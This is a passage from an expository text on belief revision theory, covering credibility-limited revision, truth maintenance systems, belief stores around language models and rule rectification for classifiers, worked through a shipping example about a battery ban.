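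Screening accepts or refuses an input as a whole. If a customer writes that the ban is a myth and the parcel weighs nine kilos, the model learns nothing about the weight. Fermé gives the example of a child who reports that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase. A sensible parent believes that the vase is broken but not that a dinosaur did it. To allow for this, he and Sven Ove Hansson proposed selective revision, in which a function f first reduces the input to an acceptable part:

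K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p)

*Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends partial acceptance to news that the world has changed. In this extension, the agent can accept more or less of the input depending on which possible world it starts from.

### Deciding which inputs are credible

Hansson and colleagues generalize screening by starting from a set C of credible sentences. Their credibility-limited revision is:

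K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p ∈ C, and K ∘ p = K otherwise

This replaces Success with a weaker condition, relative success: either the agent accepts the input or nothing changes. The definition allows any set C, however arbitrary, so they examine further conditions on it. Three of them matter most for protection:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence closure | If p ∈ C and q follows from p, then q ∈ C | Whatever follows from a credible sentence is credible. |
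| Disjunctive completeness | If (p ∨ q) ∈ C, then p ∈ C or q ∈ C | "p or q" is credible only if p or q is. |
| Element consistency | If p ∈ C, then p is consistent | No contradiction is credible. |

They proved that if C meets these conditions and treats logically equivalent sentences alike, the result is the same as screening against a core. It is also the same as choosing a set of credible worlds and accepting an input only if it is true in at least one of them. For the battery model, the credible worlds are the three that satisfy P, so the model rejects ¬b.

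An accepted input can also remove a protected fact, so refusing the wrong inputs is not enough. Suppose a customer claims c. The model accepts the claim because c is true in the credible world (not a, b, c). If the model then revises by Dalal's method, it moves to the nearest world in which c is true. That world is (a, b, c), only one atomic sentence away, and the protected rule is false there. Hansson and colleagues think there is a good case for excluding such outcomes. Their condition, strong regularity, excludes them by requiring the revised beliefs to contain every sentence whose negation is not credible. Makinson's requirement that revision keep the core has the same purpose.

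The simplest way to meet this condition is to rank only the credible worlds, as in the definition in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021). If the input is true in some credible world, the agent moves to the most plausible credible worlds where it is true. Otherwise, the agent changes nothing. The claim c then leads to (not a, b, c). The corresponding change to entrenchment keeps the first four conditions and drops Maximality, so b and the rule can be as entrenched as the logical truths.

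Subexpansion, the last of the eight AGM postulates, also has to change. Suppose the model has no belief about whether it will rain in Lyon tomorrow, and it rejects both "the ban is a myth" and "the ban is a myth and it will rain in Lyon". Its beliefs remain K after either input. Because K is compatible with rain, Subexpansion requires the result of revising by the second sentence to include K plus rain. That result is just K, so the model would already have to believe that it will rain. Hansson and colleagues avoid this by applying Subexpansion only when the agent accepts the first input.

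Some inputs call for a response between acceptance and refusal. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle level of credibility, at which the agent stops believing the input's negation but does not accept the input. This would suit the battery label. If a customer says that device A has no type L battery, the model could stop relying on the label without accepting the customer's claim, and ask someone to check.

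### When an explanation makes a denial credible

Regulators do repeal bans, so a designer might want the model to refuse a bare denial but accept one that comes with a good explanation. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) develops a theory that allows this. Each world has a lower and an upper rank. After revision by p, the worlds left open are the p-worlds whose lower rank is no higher than the smallest upper rank among the p-worlds.

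If every world's lower rank is at most its upper rank, the ranks form an interval order and at least one world always remains. Success and Consistency therefore both hold, and b is unprotected. Booth and Varzinczak also allow worlds whose lower rank is above their upper rank, which gives a more general ordering called a biorder. With a biorder, some consistent inputs leave no world open, and the agent can treat those inputs as incredible and ignore them.

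For example, if e is "the regulator has published a repeal" and we leave out a and c, there are two worlds with no ban. We can give the world with a published repeal a lower and an upper rank of 2, and the world without one a lower rank of 3 and an upper rank of 1. For the input ¬b, both lower ranks are above the smallest upper rank, which is 1, so no world remains and the model ignores the input. For "¬b and e", only the world with the repeal counts, and its lower rank equals its upper rank, so the model accepts the input.

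Booth and Varzinczak give the example of a claim that someone's five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. The claim sounds absurd until one learns that the king visited a local school that day.

This is a sensible way to treat a regulation, but it does not meet the designer's original demand, because a customer who invents a repeal notice could get the model to give up b.

### Refusing to forget

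A customer could also ask the model to stop believing in the ban without claiming that it is false. That is a request for contraction, which a test of credible inputs does not cover. Shielded contraction, which Fermé and Hansson published in 2001, handles such requests with a set R of retractable sentences. The agent contracts by p as usual if p is in R and otherwise changes nothing. The designer leaves b and the rule out of R, so the model keeps both.

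Defining revision from shielded contraction by the Levi identity would produce a contradiction when the agent revises by ¬b, because the contraction leaves b in place and the agent then adds ¬b. Fermé therefore changes the identity so that the agent adds the input only if the contraction has removed its negation. The agent then ignores ¬b, because b is still there. Fermé also shows that, under suitable conditions, shielded contraction and credibility-limited revision can each be defined from the other. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *Levi and Harper identities for non-prioritized belief base change*, study this connection for belief bases.

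Shielding a general rule from removal does not always protect the conclusions drawn from it. In *Weak-Ensconcement for Shielded Base Contraction*, Mercado, Grimaldi and Rodriguez (2023) imagine a robot called Asimov that believes it must not injure human beings and that Alex is a human. A user tells it to attack Alex, which would require it to give up "I must not hurt Alex". Under standard contraction it would have to drop one of the two beliefs, so they argue for shielding both. If only the prohibition were shielded, Asimov could keep it and stop believing that Alex is a human.

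The battery model has the same weakness because its label, a, is not protected. If a customer gets the model to give up "device A may not go by air", it keeps b and the rule but drops a. A designer who wants to keep device A off aircraft whatever customers say must also protect the label.

### Protection spreads to consequences

If a model really protects b and the rule, it must also protect what they imply together. Call a sentence protected if its negation is not credible. Under the three conditions on credibility, the argument runs as follows:

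1. Neither ¬b nor the negation of the rule is credible.
2. By disjunctive completeness, "b is false or the rule is false" is not credible either.
3. "a and c" implies that disjunction. If "a and c" were credible, single-sentence closure would make the disjunction credible too. So "a and c" is not credible.

The model therefore protects "device A does not have both a type L battery and permission to fly", although nobody put this on the list. Hansson and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the protected set contains everything its members jointly imply.

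A tester can check for this without mentioning the ban by telling the model, in one message, that device A has a type L battery and has permission to fly. A model that protects b and the rule must reject the whole message, though it could accept either half alone. A model that has only learned to repeat that type L batteries are barred would answer direct questions correctly but might still accept the message.

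Booth and Varzinczak's approach does not require credible sentences to satisfy single-sentence closure, so protecting a sentence need not protect its consequences. In the repeal example, b is protected but its consequence "b is true or there is no published repeal" is not, because the model accepts "¬b and e".

### The protected facts must be consistent together

An inconsistent set of protected facts implies every sentence, including the negation of every possible input. A model that screens inputs against such a set would therefore reject all of them and learn nothing more. If the designer instead built the same facts into the logic, the model would believe every sentence from the start.

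Checking the facts in pairs or threes would not reveal the problem, because a, b, c and the rule are inconsistent only when all four are taken together. If the compliance department protects b and the rule, the warehouse protects a, and the sales team protects c, the combined list is inconsistent even though each department's list is consistent. A core drawn from a consistent belief set is always consistent, but nobody can assume that a trained model's beliefs are consistent.

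### A false protected fact causes errors elsewhere

Suppose the designer was wrong and the regulator never barred type L batteries. Device A has one and may fly, so the true world is (a, not b, c), but the model believes a, b and not c. A carrier then correctly reports that device A may fly. The only permitted world that fits this report is (not a, b, c), so the model accepts the report and replaces its true belief that device A has a type L battery with the false belief that it doesn't.

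If a warehouse worker then checks the label and reports a, the model returns to (a, b, not c) and gives up the carrier's report. It can accept either report but not both, and it rejects any message that contains both. Whenever a set of true sentences implies that a protected fact is false, the model has to reject at least one of those sentences, so it is wrong about something the designer left unprotected.

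In philosophy of science, a similar problem is called the Duhem-Quine thesis. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado, in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*, describe it as the way auxiliary hypotheses shield a theory from refutation, and argue that human resistance to changing beliefs is often rational for related reasons. In the battery model, the label is the auxiliary hypothesis that is rejected.

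Testers should therefore look for damage in the beliefs that connect a protected fact to evidence. For example, if a model had to keep the false baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted, and was then given reports of many burnt cakes, it would have to attribute the burning to something else, such as the ovens or the recipes.

A protected fact can also become false later, for instance if the regulator repeals the ban. One precaution is to protect a dated sentence, such as "type L batteries are barred on March 1". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Katsuno and Mendelzon to attach times to beliefs in this way. A repeal in June does not contradict the dated sentence, so the model can accept both. But the model cannot infer from the dated sentence alone whether it may ship device A by air in May. It also needs to assume that bans stay in force until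 someone repeals them. If it then accepts a customer's claim that the regulator has already repealed the ban, it has to give up its belief that the ban is still in force.

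## What changes when the reasons for beliefs are recorded?

Rankings, distances and protected cores all settle a conflict by comparing beliefs with one another, without using the model's reasons for holding them. Suppose the shipping office cleared device A to fly because it knew the battery type and had no ban on that type on file. From this history, it is clear that when a ban arrives, the office should withdraw the clearance and keep the battery label. Truth maintenance systems record such histories.

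### Nodes and reasons

Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) gives a simplified account of the system he built in 1979. The system consists of nodes and reasons. A node stands for a piece of information and is either in (the program believes it) or out (the program does not). If b is out, the program does not believe that type L batteries are barred, which is weaker than believing that they are not barred.

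A reason has the form (I, O, n). It tells the program to believe n if every node in the inlist I is in and every node in the outlist O is out. The battery example needs three reasons:

| Reason | In words |
|---|---|
| ({}, {}, a) | Device A has a type L battery. |
| ({a}, {b}, c) | If device A has a type L battery and no ban is on file, it may go by air. |
| ({a, b}, {}, ¬c) | If device A has a type L battery and those are barred, it may not go by air. |

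A reason with two empty lists always holds, and its node is called a premise. The reason for c is a default, because a new belief can defeat it. Classical logic has no such defaults, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

The program then labels every node in or out, subject to two conditions. A node must be in whenever one of its reasons holds, and every node that is in must have a non-circular argument that leads back to reasons with empty inlists. Without the second condition, two beliefs that are reasons for each other, such as "the carrier accepts device A" and "device A may go by air", could keep each other in after the original clearance no longer held.

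Before the ban, a is in, b is out because it has no reason, c is in and ¬c is out. The designer now adds b as a premise:

1. b comes in.
2. The reason for c fails, because b is on its outlist. c has no other reason, so it goes out.
3. The reason for ¬c now holds, so ¬c comes in.
4. a does not depend on b, so it stays in.

This is the result the designer wanted, and it required no ranking. Under AGM, the designer had to ensure that the model held b → c less firmly than both b → a and the rule. Here, putting b on one outlist has the same effect.

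The record also helps if the regulator repeals the ban. The designer deletes the premise b, and c returns because its old reason is still recorded and holds again. An AGM contraction by b could not restore c, since contraction never adds a belief.

Some sets of reasons do not determine a single labelling. "Ship by road unless the parcel is going by sea" and "ship by sea unless it is going by road" together allow two labellings, while "believe x unless you believe x" allows none. When there are several, Doyle designed the program to choose the one closest to its current beliefs, but it only approximates this because the exact calculation is slow.

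### Tracing a contradiction back

Adding b caused no contradiction because the program held c only by default. Suppose instead that c came from a carrier's certificate that doesn't mention bans. The program would then hold both c and ¬c. It doesn't represent what its nodes mean, so the designer has to mark the conflict by making the two together a reason for a special contradiction node.

When that node comes in, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking follows the reasons back from the contradiction to find beliefs that the program holds by default. It picks one and defeats it by adding a reason for something on that belief's outlist. It never deletes a premise or a reason.

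What the program gives up therefore depends on how the designer entered a and c. In the table below, a default belief is one with its own outlist, such as "believe the label unless someone has found it to be wrong". Both b and the reason from a and b to ¬c are fixed.

| a | c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| premise | default | The program gives up c. |
| default | premise | The program gives up a. |
| default | default | The program picks one of the two. |
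| premise | premise | The contradiction stays. |

Recorded reasons can replace an entrenchment ordering only if they distinguish between the beliefs in conflict. If the conflicting beliefs are independent defaults, the designer must still choose which to give up, as in AGM.

Doyle intended the behavior in the last row. He complains that many accounts wrongly credit the system with keeping beliefs consistent. It only keeps beliefs in line with their reasons, and a contradiction that rests on no default remains as a belief. The damage is limited because the program applies no logic of its own and so does not derive every statement from the contradiction.

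### A protected fact as a premise

Doyle's system has no counterpart to the Success postulate, which made classical AGM give up b when a customer denied it. If a customer writes that the ban is a myth, the surrounding software determines what reason is recorded for ¬b. It could record a default that what customers say is believed unless there is evidence against it. Once the designer has marked b and ¬b as contradictory, backtracking defeats the customer's claim and keeps b, because the claim is the only default involved. If the software mistakenly enters ¬b as a premise, the program keeps b but also believes ¬b.

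The program gives up a premise only if someone deletes the reason for it. Protecting a premise therefore depends on who is allowed to edit the record, which is easier to control than a model's assessment of customers. If a repeal should remove a fact, the designer can put "the regulator has published a repeal" on the fact's outlist, but then has to control who can bring that node in.

Protection also extends only as far as the recorded reasons. In AGM-style theories with suitable conditions on credibility, a model that protects b and the rule must also reject the message "device A has a type L battery and may fly". Doyle's program would accept that message as a single new node without detecting the conflict, unless someone had recorded what follows from the message.

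### Labelling beliefs with their assumptions

Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objected that this makes it hard to compare two equally plausible solutions or to return to an earlier one. His work included finding faults in electronic circuits, where an engineer has to consider several explanations at once.

His system, known as the ATMS, attaches to each node a label that lists the sets of assumptions from which the node follows. Four conditions govern the label of a node n:

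- Consistency: no set in the label leads to a contradiction.
- Soundness: n follows from each set in the label, given the recorded reasons.
- Completeness: every consistent set from which n follows contains one of the sets in the label.
- Minimality: no set in the label contains another.

The system stores inconsistent sets separately as "nogoods". To find out whether n holds under a given set of assumptions, it only has to check whether that set contains one of the sets in n's label.

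The basic version has no outlists, so the absence of a ban must be an explicit assumption. Let L be "the battery label is right" and N be "no ban on type L batteries is in force". The belief a follows from L, and c follows from a and N. As before, ¬c follows from a and b.

| Node | Label before the ban | Label after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| a | {L} | {L} |
| b | no sets | { } |
| c | {L, N} | no sets |
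| ¬c | no sets | {L} |

A node with no sets in its label does not follow from any consistent assumptions. The entry { } for b is the empty set of assumptions, so b holds whatever else one assumes. The ATMS represents a premise, and hence a protected fact, in this way. Since b contradicts N, the system records {N} as a nogood and removes every set that contains N, so c loses its only support. If a customer's denial enters as an assumption, it becomes a nogood in the same way.

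Suppose that c has a second source, a carrier's stamp, and let S be the assumption that the stamp is genuine. The label of c before the ban is then {L, N} and {S}. After the ban, c follows from S and ¬c follows from L, so {L, S} becomes a nogood. The system still holds both a and c, but under different assumptions. It reports that device A may fly if the stamp is genuine, that it may not if the label is right, and that at least one of these assumptions is false. A person can then check the battery.

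A drawback of de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) is that n assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ sets, over a million for twenty assumptions. De Kleer recommends the system for tasks that need many solutions and accepts that conventional systems suit the search for a single one. Almeida and Casals note that most early systems ran only on toy examples. The two exceptions they give are DART, an expert system with a TMS-style design, and GDE, which used an ATMS for diagnosis.

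Protecting too much has a different effect in each theory. Suppose the three departments from the earlier example enter a, b, c and the rule as premises. An AGM agent that adds all four to its beliefs believes every sentence. In an ATMS, the empty set becomes a nogood, and since every set of assumptions contains the empty set, every label is empty and the system believes nothing. Doyle's program believes c, ¬c and the contradiction node, and continues its other work. Doyle's outcome is the least harmful for a company that also ships other parcels, provided someone monitors the contradiction node.

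A reason in either system also works in only one direction. From a and b the program concludes ¬c, but from b and c it doesn't conclude ¬a unless the designer adds a separate reason. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (Ramoni and Riva, 1994) describes a third type, the logic-based system, which removes this restriction. It stores the rule as "¬a or ¬b or ¬c", and whenever two of the three parts are false, it makes the third true.

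### Do beliefs need reasons?

According to the foundations theory, a rational agent should believe something only if it has a satisfactory reason. According to the rival coherence theory, the origin of a belief does not matter, and the agent may keep it as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs. The standard examples are Doyle's system for the foundations approach and AGM for the coherence approach.

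The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended coherence in his 1986 book *Change in View*. He cited experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often went on believing it after the original evidence had been discredited. He argued that this can be rational, because a person may keep a belief until there is a special reason to drop it. Gärdenfors (2011) also sided with coherence in *The dynamics of belief systems*, an essay first published in 1990. Doyle quotes Gärdenfors's main practical argument, that keeping track of sources takes a great deal of effort and is rarely useful because people seldom withdraw the justification for a belief.

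That may be true of everyday beliefs, but regulations, prices and dosage limits change often, and many other beliefs depend on them. Doyle adds that a useful program need not reason as people do. He also points out that when no reason has an outlist, update time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs the reasons mention. With outlists, the worst case is exponential, but revision from an entrenchment ordering can also take exponential time, even if the ordering never changes.

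Doyle also shows how to build Harman's conservatism into his system. When the program first believes something, it can add a default reason to keep believing it until someone directly challenges it. In the battery example, this has a drawback that Doyle does not discuss. Once c has such a reason, it no longer depends on the absence of a ban, so when b arrives, c stays in and conflicts with ¬c. If a is a premise, backtracking still gives up c. But if the program holds a by default too, backtracking has to choose between the two defaults, because the extra reason for c hides its original dependence on the absence of a ban, which would have settled the choice.

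Gärdenfors had a deeper objection, which is that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons. His example is Oscar, who wears his hat today. An agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and so that he is wearing it. If the agent gives up the belief about rain, the belief about the hat should go only if rain was Oscar's sole reason for wearing it, and the ordering can express the difference. A definition that Gärdenfors takes from Wolfgang Spohn makes this general. For two beliefs p and q:

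p is a reason for q exactly when (p ∨ q) ≤ p

In other words, the agent loses q whenever it gives up p. In the battery model, ¬b is a reason for c exactly when (¬b ∨ c) ≤ ¬b, which is equivalent to (b → c) ≤ ¬b. The AGM model gives up c on learning b under exactly the same condition. So a designer who arranges the right entrenchment has in effect recorded that the clearance depends on the absence of a ban.

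Spohn's definition fails when a belief has more than one reason. Suppose device A is not allowed to fly because of its battery and also because it is too heavy. The conclusion survives if either reason is given up, so by the definition neither is a reason for it. Doyle's program stores both reasons and drops the conclusion only when both are gone. The definition also allows reasons to be circular, as Gärdenfors himself pointed out.

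*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Dixon and Foo (1993) examined the same relation for de Kleer's ATMS in *Connections Between the ATMS and AGM Belief Revision*.

The two are equivalent but not equally easy to use. A shipping clerk can explain why the office cleared device A, but would struggle to rank "if type L batteries are barred, device A may fly" against thousands of other sentences. Doyle points out that the usual grounds for ranking beliefs, such as their recency, their specificity and the authority of their source, often conflict. He argues that combining these grounds into one ordering runs into Arrow's theorem, the result that no voting method meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

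The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against equating belief bases with foundations theories, even though beliefs derived from a base disappear once they lose their support. It also cautions against treating belief sets as a model of coherence. Coherence theorists think that beliefs support each other, but they hardly mean to include "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which a person believes only because they believe Paris is. For a designer, a belief base lists what the agent holds independently, while a truth maintenance system also stores the steps from those beliefs to everything else, including defaults that no longer apply.

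### A belief store around a language model

A trained network has no such record. If a language model learned from an old clearance list that device A may fly, nothing in its weights is labelled as the reason, and no entry links the clearance to the absence of a ban. The people in Harman's experiments likewise kept no record of their reasons. Engineers who want a record have to keep it outside the network.

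BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues presented in 2021, is an early system of this kind. It stores a language model's answers to questions together with constraints that link them. A weighted satisfiability solver then looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty for overturned answers and broken constraints. The system also includes relevant stored beliefs in later questions to the model. In a controlled experiment, the answers became more accurate and more consistent without retraining.

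To see how this works in the battery case, suppose the model asserts a with a weight of 0.9 and c with a weight of 0.7. The designer has fixed b, and the rule has a weight w. The solver then compares these options:

| What the solver gives up | Penalty |
|---|---|
| c | 0.7 |
| a | 0.9 |
| the rule | w |
| a and c | 1.6 |

The solver gives up c if w is above 0.7, but if w is below 0.7 it gives up the rule, and the ban has no effect on device A. This improves on Dalal's method, which gives no penalty for dropping the rule. If the weight on b is greater than all the other weights combined, b survives any combination of inputs.

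But the weights are a kind of entrenchment and don't record reasons. If the model happened to assign higher confidence to the clearance than to the label, the solver would drop the label, even though the office had issued the clearance assuming there was no ban.

REFLEX, a 2023 successor by Kassner and others, comes closer to recording reasons. It prompts the language model for statements that would support each candidate answer, builds a graph of the beliefs and the inferences between them, and uses a solver to remove contradictions. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy. The links still come from the model, so they can be wrong if it misjudges what supports what.

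Ramoni and Riva built a maintenance system that uses ranges of probability instead of weights, giving each sentence a lower and an upper bound. Suppose b is certain, a has a probability of 0.9, and the rule "not a, or not b, or not c" has a probability of 0.95. The chance that a is false is 0.1, so ¬c must have a probability of at least 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. If the language model also gives c a probability of 0.7, the upper bound for ¬c is 0.3. The system reports a contradiction because the lower bound is above the upper bound. A plain list of the model's answers would include the same numbers but would not show that they conflict.

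### Where an external record can fail

A language model has to turn text into entries, and its mistakes enter the store however carefully the store handles its own contents. Suppose the store already has the reason ({a}, {b}, c), and the model records the new regulation as "class L cells may not be flown". A truth maintenance system treats this as a different node from b, even though the two mean the same thing. The new node comes in, b stays out, and device A keeps its clearance. In AGM terms, the system has violated Extensionality, because the wording of the input changed the outcome. The store cannot detect the error because it does not represent what its nodes mean.

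Missing reasons are harder to find. De Kleer's design requires the problem solver, the part of the program that draws conclusions, to report every inference. A language model draws most of its conclusions inside the network and reports none of them unless the software prompts it to. If it records "device A may go by air" with the label as its only reason, adding b will not remove c. The model may also give a reason that played no part in producing its answer. A tester can look for such gaps by adding and withdrawing a premise and checking which stored conclusions change.

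Restoring a belief does not complete the work that depends on it, a difficulty de Kleer calls unouting. While the ban was in force, an agent had no reason to work out flight times or customs forms for device A. After a repeal, c comes back in along with everything the agent had already derived from it, but the conclusions the agent never reached are still missing. The agent has to find those gaps, or restart the planning and repeat some of the work.

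The store may mark b as in and c as out while the network that writes the user's reply still answers from what it learned in training. Placing the stored belief in the prompt helps only if the model follows it, and experiments on withdrawn premises directly test whether it does. A program that checks each booking against the store can block a forbidden shipment, but it will not catch a paragraph of advice based on the old rules. A classifier with a fixed set of outputs leaves less room for conflicts with the store, and the rule can be built into the model itself.

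## How can a rule be made binding on a trained classifier?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Suppose the shipping company trains one to decide whether a parcel may go by air, based on a few yes-or-no facts about it. The designer wants it to reject every parcel with a type L battery, including parcels unlike any in the training data. For many small classifiers, belief change theory offers an operation, different from AGM revision, that provably achieves this.

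### From classifier to circuit

The proofs concern Boolean circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates with binary inputs and outputs. Researchers therefore first find a circuit that gives the same output as the trained classifier on every input.

A decision tree is easy to convert into a circuit. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no conditions ending in a leaf that holds an answer. The circuit joins the conditions along each path that ends in "approve" with "and", then joins those paths with "or". An artificial neuron with binary inputs and outputs can also be written as a circuit. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1 computes (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃).

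*Editing Boolean Classifiers* (Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, 2023) lists the model types with known encodings, which include decision trees, decision lists, random forests (many trees that vote), boosted trees (trees whose scores add up), some Bayesian networks, and binary neural networks. Numerical features become threshold conditions such as "weighs over 5 kg" and "weighs over 10 kg". Anything that weighs over 10 kg also weighs over 5 kg, so the encoding also needs a domain theory, a formula that excludes impossible combinations.

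A classifier with one label y then has the form Σ_X ↔ y, where Σ_X is a formula about the input features and ↔ means "if and only if", so each input has exactly one answer.

### Soft and hard constraints

A common way to teach a classifier a rule is to add a penalty during training, so that the training process minimizes

prediction error + λ × rule violations

where the number λ sets how much violations matter. This makes the rule a soft constraint, which training can trade against accuracy. Suppose the records include forty parcels with type L batteries that the company flew before the ban. Refusing them lowers the penalty but raises the prediction error, so the best compromise may still approve some. Even a classifier with no violations in training may break the rule on a new parcel. Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2021), in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings*, add that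 penalties are no use once the classifier is trained and the training data are gone.

Correcting individual mistakes by retraining has the same weakness. In *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026) tested it on 13 datasets by trying to make decision trees agree with a more accurate boosted tree. After each disagreement, they added the input and a sample of similar ones to the training data, with the right answers, and retrained the tree. The median tree did not reach full agreement on any dataset. On a biodegradation dataset, with tree depth limited, agreement fell from 86.8% to 76.3%, because later retraining can undo earlier corrections.

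A hard constraint excludes forbidden outputs whatever the classifier has learned. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) describes one for neural networks that assign several labels at once. The network gives each set of labels a probability. The method then sets the probability of every set that breaks the rule to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.

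Suppose a network gives a parcel the label "air" with probability 0.8 and "hazardous" with probability 0.6, independently, and the rule forbids both together:

| Labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| air and hazardous | 0.48 | 0 |
| air only | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| hazardous only | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| neither | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The rule now holds, but the most likely permitted answer is to fly a parcel that the network scored as probably hazardous. The rule forbids the combination of labels but doesn't specify which one to drop, so the result depends on the network's confidence in each. The method can also be slow, because each additional label doubles the number of possible label sets.

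### Why revision gives the wrong result

If a classifier is a formula and the rule is a formula, revising one by the other seems the obvious way to make the rule binding. Suppose the classifier approves exactly the devices on the office's clearance list (y ↔ x₁), and the new rule is to approve exactly the devices without a type L battery (y ↔ x₂). There are four kinds of parcel:

| On the list (x₁) | No type L battery (x₂) | Classifier | Rule | After revision | What the designer wants |
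|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | approve | refuse | no answer | refuse |
| no | yes | refuse | approve | no answer | approve |
| no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The two formulas are consistent, since both can be true of the parcels in the top and bottom rows. When an input is consistent with the old beliefs, Inclusion and Vacuity require revision simply to add it. But the classifier and the rule together imply x₁ ↔ x₂, which means that the listed devices are exactly the ones without type L batteries. Revision has turned a rule about approvals into a claim about which parcels exist. The revised beliefs don't classify a listed device with a type L battery, the kind of parcel the ban was meant to stop.

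This happens because AGM treats possible worlds as rival descriptions of one actual world, so eliminating some of them is progress. In a classifier, however, each world holds the answer for a different input, so the designer needs all of them.

### Rectification

Coste-Marquis and Marquis therefore defined a new operation, rectification, which changes answers and never discards inputs. Write Σ for the classifier's circuit, T for the rule and x for an input. Σ(x) is the set of labels the classifier gives x, and T(x) is everything the rule requires of those labels. F(T, x) is the list of labels that the rule settles individually, and it is empty if the rule contradicts itself on x. The classifier can comply with the rule in three ways, from strictest to loosest:

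- Classification compliance: the rule settles every label, and the classifier gives exactly those labels.
- Knowledge compliance: the classifier's labels satisfy the rule.
- Fact compliance: the classifier gives every label in F(T, x).

Suppose the rule is that parcels with type L batteries go by road or by sea. A classifier that labels such a parcel "road" satisfies the rule, so it is knowledge-compliant. One that gives it neither label breaks the rule but is still fact-compliant, because the rule does not settle either label individually.

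Six postulates define rectification, written Σ ⋆ T:

| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| RE1 | The result still gives every input exactly one set of labels. |
| RE2 | If the classifier is fact-compliant on an input, its answer there does not change. |
| RE3 | The result is fact-compliant on every input. |
| RE4 | If the rule is inconsistent, nothing changes. |
| RE5 | Logically equivalent classifiers and rules give equivalent results. |
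| RE6 | Only what the formulas imply about features and labels matters, so auxiliary variables have no effect. |

One operation that satisfies all six applies Dalal's method to each input separately:

(Σ ⋆ T)(x) = Σ(x) revised by F(T, x)

In practice, making a rule binding on a classifier means setting the labels that the rule determines and leaving the others unchanged. Dalal's method gave up the rule in the battery model, but it cannot do so here. The features are fixed and the rule comes from outside the classifier, so only the labels can change.

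RE2 can prevent a rule with an "or" in it from being enforced. A classifier that gives a parcel neither "road" nor "sea" is fact-compliant, so every rectification operator must leave its answer unchanged, even though it breaks the rule. The same problem arises with "never both air and hazardous". Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that requiring knowledge compliance everywhere would contradict RE2. They sketch a variant that leaves an answer unchanged only if it satisfies the whole rule, which a designer needs for rules of this kind.

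They also compared rectification with the AGM postulates in the six-part version by Katsuno and Mendelzon:

| Postulate | AGM counterpart | Rectification operators |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Success | none satisfies it |
| R2 | Inclusion and Vacuity | none satisfies it |
| R3 | Consistency | all satisfy it |
| R4 | Extensionality | all satisfy it |
| R5 | Superexpansion | none satisfies it |
| R6 | Subexpansion | none satisfies it |

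The operation for enforcing rules fails Success because a rule can imply something about inputs as well as labels, for instance that no parcel weighs over 30 kg. Success would require the result to imply this too, whereas RE1 requires an answer for a parcel of 31 kg. RE3 covers the part of Success that concerns labels. R2 fails because, in cases like the clearance list, it would leave some parcels without an answer.

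Rectification is closer to belief update, the operation that adjusts beliefs when the world has changed. Every rectification operator satisfies five of the eight update postulates. The two are similar because update also changes each possible world separately.

### Classifiers with a single label

With several labels, more than one operator can satisfy the postulates. For example, if the rule forces the label "hazardous", the postulates do not determine whether the label "fragile" may change too. Coste-Marquis and Marquis proved in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (2023) that only one operator satisfies the postulates when the classifier has a single label y and the formulas mention only y and the features.

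The proof has four cases, because on a given input a rule can require y, require ¬y, require nothing, or contradict itself. RE3 determines the answer in the first two cases, and RE2 keeps the old answer in the other two. These cases cover every input, so there is exactly one result.

The result also has a compact formula. Let T(y) be the rule with y set to true, and T(¬y) the rule with y set to false. The rule requires approval when T(y) holds and T(¬y) doesn't, and refusal in the opposite case. The rectified classifier approves the inputs that satisfy

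(Σ_X ∧ ¬(T(¬y) ∧ ¬T(y))) ∨ (T(y) ∧ ¬T(¬y))

The revised circuit approves a case if the rule requires approval, or if the original classifier approved it and the rule does not require refusal. A program can build this circuit in time proportional to the combined size of the classifier and the rule.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis illustrate the formula with a bank's loan classifier. It accepts applicants who have a high income but have not repaid an earlier loan, and those who have a low income and debts. Alice, an experienced employee, adds two rules: accept applicants with a low income and no debts, and refuse anyone who has not repaid an earlier loan.

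| Applicant | Before | Alice's rules | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| low income, repaid, no debts | refuse | accept | accept |
| low income, repaid, debts | accept | no requirement | accept |
| low income, not repaid, no debts | refuse | contradictory | refuse |
| low income, not repaid, debts | accept | refuse | refuse |
| high income, repaid | refuse | no requirement | refuse |
| high income, not repaid | accept | refuse | refuse |

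The rectified classifier approves loans for people with low incomes who have repaid a loan, but refuses people with high incomes who have done the same. Alice would probably object, but rectification only makes her rules binding. They do not cover high earners who have repaid, so the original mistake remains.

The third row shows that when rules conflict, the classifier keeps its old answer and nothing alerts Alice to the problem. If two departments issue rules that conflict on some cases, neither rule binds the classifier on those cases, so someone has to check for conflicts beforehand.

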